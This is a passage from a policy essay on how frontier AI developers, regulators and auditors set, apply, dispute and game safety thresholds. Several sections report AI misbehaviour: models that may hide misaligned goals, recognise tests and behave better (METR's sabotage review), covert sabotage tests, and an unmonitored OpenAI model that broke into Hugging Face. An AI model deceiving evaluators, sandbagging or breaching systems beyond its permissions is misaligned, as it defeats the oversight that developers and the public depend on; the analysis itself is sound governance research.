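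The policy requires approval from the board and the Trust if a marginal risk argument plays "a major role", but it doesn't say who decides whether it does. Presumably the officer decides, as with other questions of interpretation. An executive who expected the board to refuse could present the argument as a minor one. The board would still receive the report and the staff's criticisms of it, but could object only after the decision had been made.

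The finding also affects outside scrutiny. If the public risk report is heavily redacted, Anthropic must obtain an external review when it concludes that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold. If it concludes that the model fell just short, no review is required, although the Trust can still request one.

Anthropic leaves itself the most freedom over the response. Since February 2026, its policy has separated what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises to delay a model in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has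 strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Both promises depend on findings about other companies, and Anthropic makes those findings too. It admits that it will often lack the information it needs. If a rival has an equally capable model but publishes almost nothing about its safeguards, neither promise applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and can't show that the rival is careful. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but its executives would then decide.

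At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation to "leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone they designate. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI says the group can't "filibuster", because leadership may decide without it. The group also makes recommendations on proposed changes to the framework, and leadership decides on them. One person can therefore choose the advisers, approve changes to the criteria, and decide whether a model meets them, though the board may reverse a decision.

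OpenAI does limit one kind of waiver. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only after rigorously confirming what the rival has done and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. That minimum could be low, since OpenAI would meet it by being slightly more careful than a reckless competitor. Anthropic, by comparison, requires its board's approval before relying heavily on a similar argument.

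The main outside check on OpenAI's leadership is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the company. Under the terms on which Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure, the committee can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release" (Delaware News, 2025). It can therefore stop a model without first settling what threshold terms such as "many" or "hardened" mean.

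Fortune (2025) described the committee as a four-person panel led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter later testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group's report on the restructuring, calls this encouraging but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. The committee's members are part-time, and the report found no public evidence that they have their own staff to help oversee the company.

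A committee without staff depends on the evidence the company gives it, and the state of the team that gathers that evidence is in dispute. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, which OpenAI denies. In September, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to the committee. He has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He has no vote on the company's board, which gives him some distance from its commercial decisions.

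OpenAI had to apply this arrangement to Astra while the rules were still unfinished. It had written in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way, and two weeks later OpenAI found that Astra met the Critical threshold in the old text. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising the safeguards when it needed them. A company that writes its response while it is making the finding, as OpenAI did, can choose safeguards it already knows it can deliver.

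Google DeepMind discloses the least. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single paragraph on governance and doesn't name the "appropriate governance function" that accepts the remaining risk. Google (2026) reports that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and that a separate council on artificial general intelligence includes senior managers and directors of Alphabet, the parent company. A GovAI team member's commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, points out that the framework still doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

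Google's framework recommends a level of security for each critical capability level, but it also lets Google accept a lower one if Google judges that adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer judged its security by its rivals', all of them could stay below the recommended level without breaking any rule.

### What state and European law add

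Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, and all three laws leave developers to write their own thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's similar law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028.

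Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group Midas Project, remarked to Fortune (2026) on "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Still, the law lets California's attorney general seek penalties against a developer that ignores its own framework. Before 2026, such a developer mainly risked embarrassment.

State law also sets a numerical threshold for catastrophe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules, covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. This sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an accident that kills 1,000 people, and another has a 1 in 10 chance of contributing to one that kills 40. The first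 causes an average of 0.1 deaths a year and the second causes 4, but only the first can count as catastrophic by its death toll, and someone still has to decide whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is a "material" risk.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the term's plain meaning, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". An accident that killed 60 people would exceed the statutory death threshold but probably fall well short of the policy's meaning. Anthropic addresses the statutory definitions in a separate compliance document, so each document can use the meaning that suits its purpose.

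Having two documents also lets a company choose which promises a court might enforce. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's legal framework a "watered-down version" of its Preparedness Framework. The legal text leaves out the promise to stop developing a model that reaches Critical, and it says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside experts' input. If SB 53 penalties apply only to the legal document, OpenAI could break the omitted promises without breaking that law. OpenAI says it separated the two because the Preparedness Framework is meant to evolve and to go beyond legal requirements. A company might well promise less if every ambitious promise could lead to a fine. The GovAI commentary describes the separation as unnecessary and welcomes that Google DeepMind appears not to have made one.

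The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses more directly what level of risk is acceptable. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define their own measurable tiers for each serious risk and decide for themselves what level of remaining risk is acceptable. They must also explain how they make that decision and leave a safety margin.

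OpenAI sets three risk tiers for cyberattacks. The second and third largely repeat the wording of High and Critical, including the terms "reasonably hardened" and "many", in a document written for regulators. OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level, and that deciding whether a model has reached a tier takes "holistic judgment". For harmful manipulation, such as election interference, it gives no tiers and calls its approach exploratory. European officials can ask OpenAI to justify these choices, which readers of a voluntary policy can't do, but the officials start from a scale that the company drew up.

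### The federal order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government exercised all three powers itself. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the outcome as licensing in practice.

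The public knows very little about the criteria. The executive order describes the access officials want, but access isn't a condition for blocking a model. When Anthropic's models came back, the company had added a classifier to stop a reported way around the models' filters. Officials may therefore have been more worried about weak safeguards than about the models' abilities, but this is only an inference. In early November, the administration was still withholding information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

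A government can publish a trigger condition without publishing the tests, as OpenAI did with its Critical level. There are reasons to keep some details secret, since attackers could learn what a model is good at from a list of the tests it failed, and some of the evidence may be classified. But until officials publish a condition, a developer with a new model can't tell in advance whether it will be next, and outsiders can't check whether the government would treat two companies with equally dangerous models alike.

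Anthropic had asked for government power of this kind on 10 June, two days before the order. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's proposal for legal authority to block risky models, with fines tied to a company's global revenue. A company can support that authority and still want to see the criteria before officials use it.

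### Who should set the criteria?

On grounds of knowledge and speed, developers have the best claim to set and apply the criteria. They can test a model before anyone else has seen it, and they know which tests have stopped being useful. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra within a day, while a legislature would need months to revise a definition. But knowing what a model can do doesn't entitle a company to decide how much risk other people should bear. Developers also lose money when a tripwire fires. Karnofsky described the pressure at Anthropic to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, and publishing more information doesn't remove that pressure. Williams and Freund valued Anthropic's new risk reports for their transparency but noted that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

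Anthropic's policy says the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. Anthropic doesn't defend self-judgment as a permanent arrangement.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how private auditors could do much of this work. Auditors would interview staff, examine confidential material such as training processes, governance records and model internals, and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on. They would assign each audit one of four assurance levels, according to how much confidence it deserves. The first level matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. The second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, involves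 more access and less reliance on the company's word. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

An auditor also needs criteria to audit against. If the only criteria are in the company's own framework, the auditor can confirm that the right people signed the right report but has no say in what "significantly help" means. Brundage and colleagues partly anticipate this problem. They want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria instead of just validating the company's. They also want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. For example, an audit that cleared a model because its filters were hard to bypass would expire when somebody published a reliable bypass.

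Giving auditors that much discretion creates a new conflict of interest, because auditors paid by their clients have a reason to choose lenient criteria. The proposed remedies come mostly from other industries. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a friendly firm, and wait before moving to or from a job at a developer. A nonprofit modeled on the body that supervises accounting firms in the United States would oversee the auditors under government-approved standards and could revoke their accreditation. These measures would make auditors more independent, but they wouldn't give a private firm the standing to decide how much risk a country should accept.

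A regulator has that standing, at least in a democracy, and can bind every developer in its jurisdiction at once. If one rule applied to all four companies in the earlier example about marginal risk, none of them could use the other three as a reason to continue. The June order shows that a government can act fast, contrary to a common objection, though the public got no criteria in that case. Lack of expertise, the other usual objection, is easier to fix, since a regulator can hire specialists or rely on accredited auditors for the technical findings. Political influence is harder to guard against, because officials who apply an unpublished standard can favour or punish a company without anyone outside being able to tell.

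The argument for letting the public decide is that ordinary people would bear most of the harm. A vote on the wording of a virology test would be pointless, but people don't need to know virology to say how many needless delays they would accept to avoid one disaster, which is what Ana and Ben disagreed about. Elections measure such judgments poorly, because voters choose between candidates on many issues at once. People in other countries, who could die in the same pandemic, get no vote.

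None of these groups has to hold all three powers. A legislature could define the harm and set the highest acceptable chance of it. Accredited auditors could judge whether a developer has shown that its model meets that standard, using tests they can update without a new law. A regulator could grant waivers, with published reasons. The developer would supply the evidence and could still stop earlier on its own judgment, as OpenAI's safety committee already can. This arrangement would take time, and the legislature's limit might be more precise than anyone can measure. A trial with 153 participants could not show whether AI had doubled novices' success in a laboratory, so no auditor could show today that a model's yearly chance of causing a pandemic is below 1 in 10,000. The legislature would also have to set a default for cases the evidence can't settle, which would outnumber those it can.

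## How disagreements over a trigger are settled

However a developer divides these powers, somebody will eventually think it has got a finding wrong. Staff and outsiders can object, but the people who made the finding usually decide what to do about the objection. AI developers offer nothing quite like a court appeal, in which the losing side can take its case to judges who had no part in the first decision.

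### How staff and reviewers can object at Anthropic

If an employee suspects that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises these steps:

1. The employee submits a report, with or without a name. Possible recipients include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, a board member must be among them.
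2. The company investigates promptly and documents what it finds.
3. If the complaint holds up, the company takes "appropriate and proportional corrective action".
4. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, and hears promptly about any well-founded one that involves a material safety risk. In that case Anthropic may also tell the public, but doesn't have to.

AIWI, an initiative that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, notes that this channel covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, not other misconduct.

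Corrective action could include halting a deployment, but nothing has to stop while the company investigates. The procedure suits breaches that leave a record, such as a missed deadline, much better than arguments about what "significantly" means, because the officer has the authority to interpret the policy. An employee who finds the officer's reading too lenient is objecting to a decision the officer was entitled to make. Employees can also make an informal inquiry about a possible violation, an option Anthropic introduced internally in February 2026. This may be a better way to raise such doubts. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its findings were right.

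Staff can also object before a finding is final. After Anthropic's experts draft a risk report, the company asks for internal feedback on weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the officer see this feedback before they decide, and the board and the Trust see it afterwards. At least 200 employees get the unredacted final report. The critics can't block the report, and Anthropic doesn't promise to publish their feedback. It did publish such feedback for a trial report in October 2025, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released with a review by two other Anthropic employees and one by METR.

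External reviewers have the strongest right to dissent in public. Their reviews must cover whether the report gives enough information, how sound its reasoning is, where and why they disagree with its key claims, and whether the redactions are reasonable. Anthropic asks them to publish within 30 days of receiving the report and promises not to restrict what they write except to protect confidential information. But they receive the report at about the same time as the board, after the executives have decided. thezvi pointed out that the Trust had not used its power to request a review for the August 2026 report.

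| Procedure | Who decides what happens next | Can the objector stop a release? | Does the public see the objection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of non-compliance | The company, after investigating | No, though the company could | Only if Anthropic or the employee discloses it |
| Internal critique | Chief executive and officer | No | Not necessarily |
| External review | Chief executive and officer | No | Yes, except for confidential details |

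### METR's reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

METR reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on Opus 4.6 in the spring of 2026, including the sabotage report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the report's finding of very low risk but raises two major objections to the argument for that finding.

One objection concerned a claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR marked itself "uncertain" about this, because a model may recognise that a test is artificial and behave better than usual, and because METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. The other objection was that Anthropic had given very little evidence of the limits of what the model could do on its own.

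Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions in private, and some of the answers changed METR's mind. METR had wanted to know more about whether the training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power. Anthropic sent further results and said its automated scan had failed on 4 percent of the tasks, but a basic human check had found nothing more worrying in them. METR then downgraded its objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed that a published test of covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained unnoticed errors.

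These exchanges settled several points, but only for the participants. Anthropic's public report doesn't contain the new information, so outsiders can see that METR softened an objection but can't check whether it should have.

METR's other review, of the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research, criticised both the staff survey and Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that progress could speed up enormously without full automation, for instance if AI ran every experiment while people still chose the direction. Anthropic's current threshold does cover this kind of acceleration. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology.

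METR expected much smaller corrections in response. Anthropic would correct its count of the survey answers and add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools that staff had been asked to imagine. METR prepared an updated review that dropped those two complaints and kept the larger ones. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the original review, which assesses the report as Anthropic first wrote it.

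Under the trial arrangement for this review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It didn't, and it redacted nothing, but METR wants future arrangements to allow only redactions. The timing is a harder problem, because METR published the review on 8 May, three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and a month after it announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. If METR had found a critical flaw, the finding would have come too late to affect the release.

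### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need more safeguards?

OpenAI's framework requires certain models to have safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. In February 2026, after OpenAI began treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks, the Midas Project claimed that this triggered the requirement and that OpenAI had released the model without meeting it. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a breach could lead to fines.

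In the system card published at the model's release, OpenAI had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It acknowledged that readers could take the framework to require these safeguards for "any internal deployment classified as High capability in cybersecurity". OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods.

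On the broader reading, OpenAI needed a formal report on its safeguards against internal risks. It conceded that it monitored the internal use of its models only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for such a report. On its own reading, it needed one only if the model had long-range autonomy.

OpenAI's reading makes sense as policy, because a model that can break into computers but soon loses track of its plan is poorly equipped for a long campaign against its developer. That is a reason to write the rule that way, but the dispute was about what OpenAI had already written. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said of the framework that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

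Even if OpenAI was right about the wording, somebody still had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for that, so it relied on substitutes, such as a coding benchmark, and on the opinion of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

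OpenAI also resolved its two doubts about the model in opposite ways. It assumed the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out. It could not reliably measure long-range autonomy, but assumed the model lacked it because substitute tests hadn't shown it. If OpenAI had handled the doubt about autonomy the way it handled the one about cyber capability, the safeguards might have been required on either reading.

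OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law, and promised to state its intended meaning more explicitly in later versions of the framework. The California attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. No ruling or penalty appears to have followed, so it remains unclear whether a developer can comply with SB 53 by following its own reading of an ambiguous promise. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. That would have taken little effort, and critics could then have debated the rule itself instead of what OpenAI had meant by it.

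### Did Anthropic owe an earlier report on Mythos?

Anthropic faced a similar complaint two months later, over a deadline. The blog post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* compares the company's actions with the requirements in version 3.0 of its policy.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Version 3.0 takes effect, and Anthropic deploys Mythos Preview internally |
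| Some weeks before 7 April | Partner companies begin using the model |
| About 25 March | Earliest date on which a discussion of the internal deployment could have been due |
| 2 April | Version 3.1 changes part of the rule |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and publishes a risk assessment |
| 26 May | Version 3.3 revises the rule on updates again |

The policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly" deployed a significantly more capable model, but didn't define "publicly". If any use outside the company counts, the discussion was due when the first partners got access, weeks before it appeared. If only access for the general public counts, it wasn't due at all, because Mythos Preview wasn't available to them. Anthropic's system card suggested a reading in between, since it cited this rule when the company announced the model and extended access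 to more than 40 further organisations. The post's author saw no principled reason to count those organisations but not the earlier partners, which included Apple, Google and Microsoft.

Another rule, for internal deployments, gave Anthropic 30 days to publish a discussion after "determining" that an internal model could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) appeared 42 days after the internal deployment and described the risk from misalignment as very low but higher than for earlier models. The author asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether a small increase in a very low risk was "significant". It thought there was a strong case that it was, but the author found the text too ambiguous to tell. The 30 days also ran from the determination, and the policy set no deadline for making one. If Anthropic reached its determination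 after about 8 March, it published on time.

The author thought the first complaint was probably right and the second unclear. The author didn't think either mattered much for safety in itself, but thought a company that can't follow its own checklist on easy questions is unlikely to do better on hard ones.

Anthropic does not seem to have answered publicly. In the comments, one reader defended the company, arguing that "public deployment" naturally means access for the general public and suggesting that the passage in the system card was just careless drafting. Another was tired of such defences and thought a company should stop making ambiguous promises if it doesn't want people to hold it to ones it never intended. Courts may similarly read an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it. Applying that rule to safety frameworks would have counted against both Anthropic and OpenAI,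 and would give developers a reason to remove ambiguities before a release.

The later revisions fixed part of the problem. Under version 3.4, Anthropic compares an internal model with all models whose risks it has already analysed in public, and the policy names the relevant risks as misalignment and automated research. This is clearer than the old comparison with "public models". But the policy still doesn't define public deployment, the 30 days still run from a determination that has no deadline, and the risks must still "significantly" exceed earlier ones, so Anthropic could have the same argument over its next model. Anthropic does promise to review, in each risk report, the internal deployments made since the last one and to say whether those decisions still seem reasonable.

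### Emergency declarations at the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) has made contested findings of this kind in public for much longer. Its director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" under the International Health Regulations, a treaty in force since 2007. The trigger is an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response, and "extraordinary" is as open to argument as "significant". A committee of outside experts advises the director-general, who makes the decision.

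The committee on the new coronavirus first met on 22 and 23 January 2020, when China had fewer than 600 confirmed cases. The chair told reporters that members had split about evenly over whether the outbreak met the condition for an emergency, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare one. The committee met again a week later, when China had more than 7,700 cases and the virus was spreading between people in several other countries. It agreed that the condition was met, and Tedros declared an emergency the same day.

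More evidence resolved much of that disagreement, but members at the first meeting also disagreed because the rules let them recommend only a full emergency or none. According to the committee's published statement, several thought it too early for a declaration because of its "restrictive and binary nature", though they agreed that the situation was urgent. The committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

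More evidence did not settle the WHO emergency committee's disagreement over mpox in 2022. In June, when there were about 3,000 cases, the committee advised against declaring an emergency. By its next meeting, in July, there were more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories, and the members still could not reach a consensus. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's director-general, told reporters that nine had opposed a declaration and six had supported one. He declared an emergency anyway, the first time a director-general had done so without the committee's backing. WHO published the arguments on each side. Opponents pointed out that the disease was rarely severe and that most cases were still in one group, men who have sex with men. Supporters expected further spread and thought early action could limit it. New cases began to fall within weeks, though it is hard to know how much the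 declaration contributed.

Governments could see from the vote count that Tedros had acted on a close call, and they could read why nine experts would have waited. When OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group confirmed a finding, readers can't tell whether the group was unanimous or divided five to four. OpenAI could publish the count and the main reasons for dissent without naming anyone or revealing how an attacker might misuse the model. A published count would also discourage a company from contacting only the dissenters afterwards, as Anthropic did with its survey on Opus 4.6, because the company would have to explain any change in the count.

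The mpox decision also shows the value of naming one person who must decide. A committee that needed consensus would have left the matter open while cases multiplied. Tedros could settle it in two days and then had to defend his choice. Anthropic and OpenAI also say who decides. But a chief executive who overrules divided advisers to release a model has a conflict of interest that Tedros didn't have. Although Tedros faces pressure from governments, he doesn't sell anything that an emergency would delay. A chief executive with the same power therefore needs an outside check, such as OpenAI's safety committee.

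In 2022 the United States proposed the intermediate alert that the committee had requested, for events that fell short of an emergency but still called for attention. Countries instead adopted amendments in June 2024, in force since September 2025, that added a level above the existing international emergency. The new level, a "pandemic emergency", is an international emergency that, among other things, is spreading widely or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems. It may help governments tell a catastrophe from a lesser emergency, but it would not have helped the members who hesitated in January 2020, because they were deciding whether to declare an emergency at all.

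AI developers could add the lower alarm level that WHO left out. Suppose the members of an advisory group put the chance that a model is dangerous at anywhere from 10 to 40 percent. They all think extra monitoring is justified above 5 percent and a pause only above 50. If a single alarm triggers both, they will all vote against it, and the model won't get the extra monitoring they all wanted. With two alarms, they will all vote for the lower one without having to agree on the exact probability. OpenAI did something similar with Astra when it tightened security based on a "cannot rule out" judgment and left the Critical finding for later. Each extra level creates another boundary to argue about, but a mistake at any one of them does less harm.

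## How triggers are gamed

Gaming a tripwire means changing whether it fires without changing the danger it was written for. The disputes in the previous section could all have arisen between people acting in good faith, but a developer with a model ready to release benefits if the tripwire doesn't fire. The developer also controls much of what makes it fire, including the tests, the wording and how it classifies the release. Gaming doesn't have to be deliberate, because a team under deadline pressure that sincerely prefers the convenient reading every time will get much the same result as a team that set out to cheat.

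### Vague conditions and precise ones

People game a vague condition by interpreting it in their favor. If a threshold covers models that "significantly help" an amateur, a company can decide that a 40 percent improvement isn't significant. The company doesn't have to alter a test or a document, and outsiders can't show that it broke the rule, because the rule has no figure for what counts as significant.

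A precise condition leaves less room for interpretation, so people manipulate the score instead. Suppose a tripwire fires when a model completes at least half of 40 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 55 percent. In a single run, the model has about a 21 percent chance of scoring below half by luck. If the developer runs the test three times and reports the lowest score, that chance rises to about 51 percent. The developer could also test the model before its last round of training, or stop training just below the threshold.

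Another way to game a number is to improve the proxy and nothing else. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to move it. Suppose a developer may release a model once its filter blocks 95 percent of a set of known attacks. The filter now blocks 80 percent of them and 60 percent of attacks that use newer methods, and real attackers use each kind half the time. The engineers train the filter on the known attacks, then relax it elsewhere to reduce wrongful refusals.

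| | Known attacks blocked (the test) | New attacks blocked | Real attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| After training on the known attacks | 98% | 60% | 79% |
| After also relaxing the filter elsewhere | 98% | 40% | 69% |

The final version passes easily but gives slightly less protection than the one that failed. Each step was reasonable, since engineers should fix known weaknesses and reduce wrongful refusals. The mistake is to keep treating the score as an estimate of how many real attacks the filter stops.

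OpenAI sets score limits for its automated tests in advance, but it also bases its finding on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. By using that judgment, OpenAI can catch a model whose score is misleadingly low, but it can also excuse a model whose score is high.

### Testing too weakly

A developer can also keep a score down by making little effort to draw out a model's abilities. In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its own policy in the first year. Besides the late tests and missing compute margin described earlier, it said that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Leaving out the repeated tries can lower the score considerably. A model that solves a problem in 15 percent of its attempts has an 80 percent chance of solving it at least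 once in ten. A score of 15 percent from a test that allows one attempt therefore understates how useful the model would be to an attacker who can try repeatedly and recognise a correct answer.

Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models' capabilities was low. The blog post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* disagreed, because the company's own report on Claude 3 had said it expected to have "substantially under-elicited" that model. An Anthropic employee replied that the under-elicitation was significant, but that the model was too far below the thresholds for better testing to change the result. The post also considered a different result unlikely. Weak testing does little harm when a model is far below a threshold, but a developer needs good tests to know how far below it is.

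The remaining lapse was that Anthropic had replaced the example tasks named in its policy for testing autonomy without revising the policy. The company said the old text was ambiguous about whether it had to, and that the new tasks were a better test. The post's author had made the more serious accusation that Anthropic was passing off a real threshold as a warning level. A commenter checked the documents and found that a model reached the threshold by completing more than half of a broad class of tasks, while the warning level applied only to five examples. Anthropic had therefore not moved the threshold, though five tasks made a poor test of it, because a model able to do 60 percent of such tasks would have about a one-in-three chance of passing two or fewer of the five. The author apologised and corrected the accusation.

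Anthropic concluded from its review that it needed to make its rules more flexible and track its compliance better. Both conclusions may be right, although a company that wanted to escape its rules would also conclude that they should be more flexible.

Sometimes the developer hasn't switched the tripwire on. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. That is believable, but monitoring is expensive, so a developer that is allowed to skip it for harmless models has an incentive to conclude that a model is harmless. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so staff no longer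 have to judge whether each one seems dangerous.

Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, so a developer that tests thoroughly may still get a misleading score.

### Narrowing a requirement shortly before it applies

Anthropic's stricter safeguards, ASL-3, include a security standard meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights. Until May 2025, the standard covered theft by the company's own staff, except for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, roughly those employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to.

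Anthropic called the revision minor. It said the weapons threshold was about large numbers of people getting an unfiltered model, and that they were more likely to get one by bypassing the filters than through theft. It said the threshold for automated research was mainly about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal the model.

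Each point is open to reasonable objections. Someone might steal the weights for commercial reasons, and if copies spread, amateurs would have an unfiltered model after all. A less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research. Hackers often break in through an employee's account, so a company that isn't protected against its staff is less protected against outsiders too. Anthropic also didn't say how many people it meant by "relatively few".

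A company may have an innocent reason for changing a standard shortly before a deadline, since it may only find out which parts are expensive or pointless when it has to meet them. If so, many honest corrections will also come at that point.

### Lower requirements when rivals have none

Some frameworks let a developer weaken its safeguards if a competitor doesn't have comparable ones, on the grounds that strict safeguards achieve little when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic has had some form of this exception since its first policy, but the exception has grown:

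| Policy | What would release Anthropic from its usual requirements | What it would do in return |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and make the case publicly, as far as possible |
| October 2024 | Another developer passing a threshold, or about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
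| Since February 2026 | No exception needed: Anthropic promises a delay only if it clearly leads, or if all its relevant rivals have strong safety measures | Publish its reasoning about competitors if it relies on them |

In 2023 Anthropic needed an emergency to justify going ahead, but now its promise to delay applies only if it has clear evidence about its competitors. If a rival adopts a much better protection at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic also promises under the current policy to make a "significant effort" to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

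*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepts the idea behind the 2024 exception but argues that a company using it should be blunter about the danger, for example by stating how many casualties it expects to cause each year. A company that had to publish such a figure would be less tempted to use the exception for convenience.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) summarises the clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards on the conditions described earlier. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism. It requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, which limits a race to the bottom. If every developer adopted the same clause, the one with the weakest safeguards could never use it, so they couldn't keep undercutting one another. But one rival without such a clause could still determine how far everyone else could relax their safeguards.

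OpenAI can also take rivals into account without meeting any of those conditions. It has its Safety Advisory Group consider "the baseline risk from other deployments", including competitors' models, when judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A careless release by a rival raises that baseline and makes the risk OpenAI adds look smaller. The group could then accept weaker safeguards without anyone announcing that a requirement had changed.

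### Calling a release minor

A developer that ships an update every few weeks can't fully assess each one, and trying to would take staff away from the models that matter most. OpenAI's framework therefore covers every frontier model the company plans to release, but covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller ones trained to imitate a larger one) only if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

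A company learns that an increase was unexpectedly large by testing, but classifying the release as incremental exempts it from the tests. A short automated check of every update would avoid this problem with little extra work.

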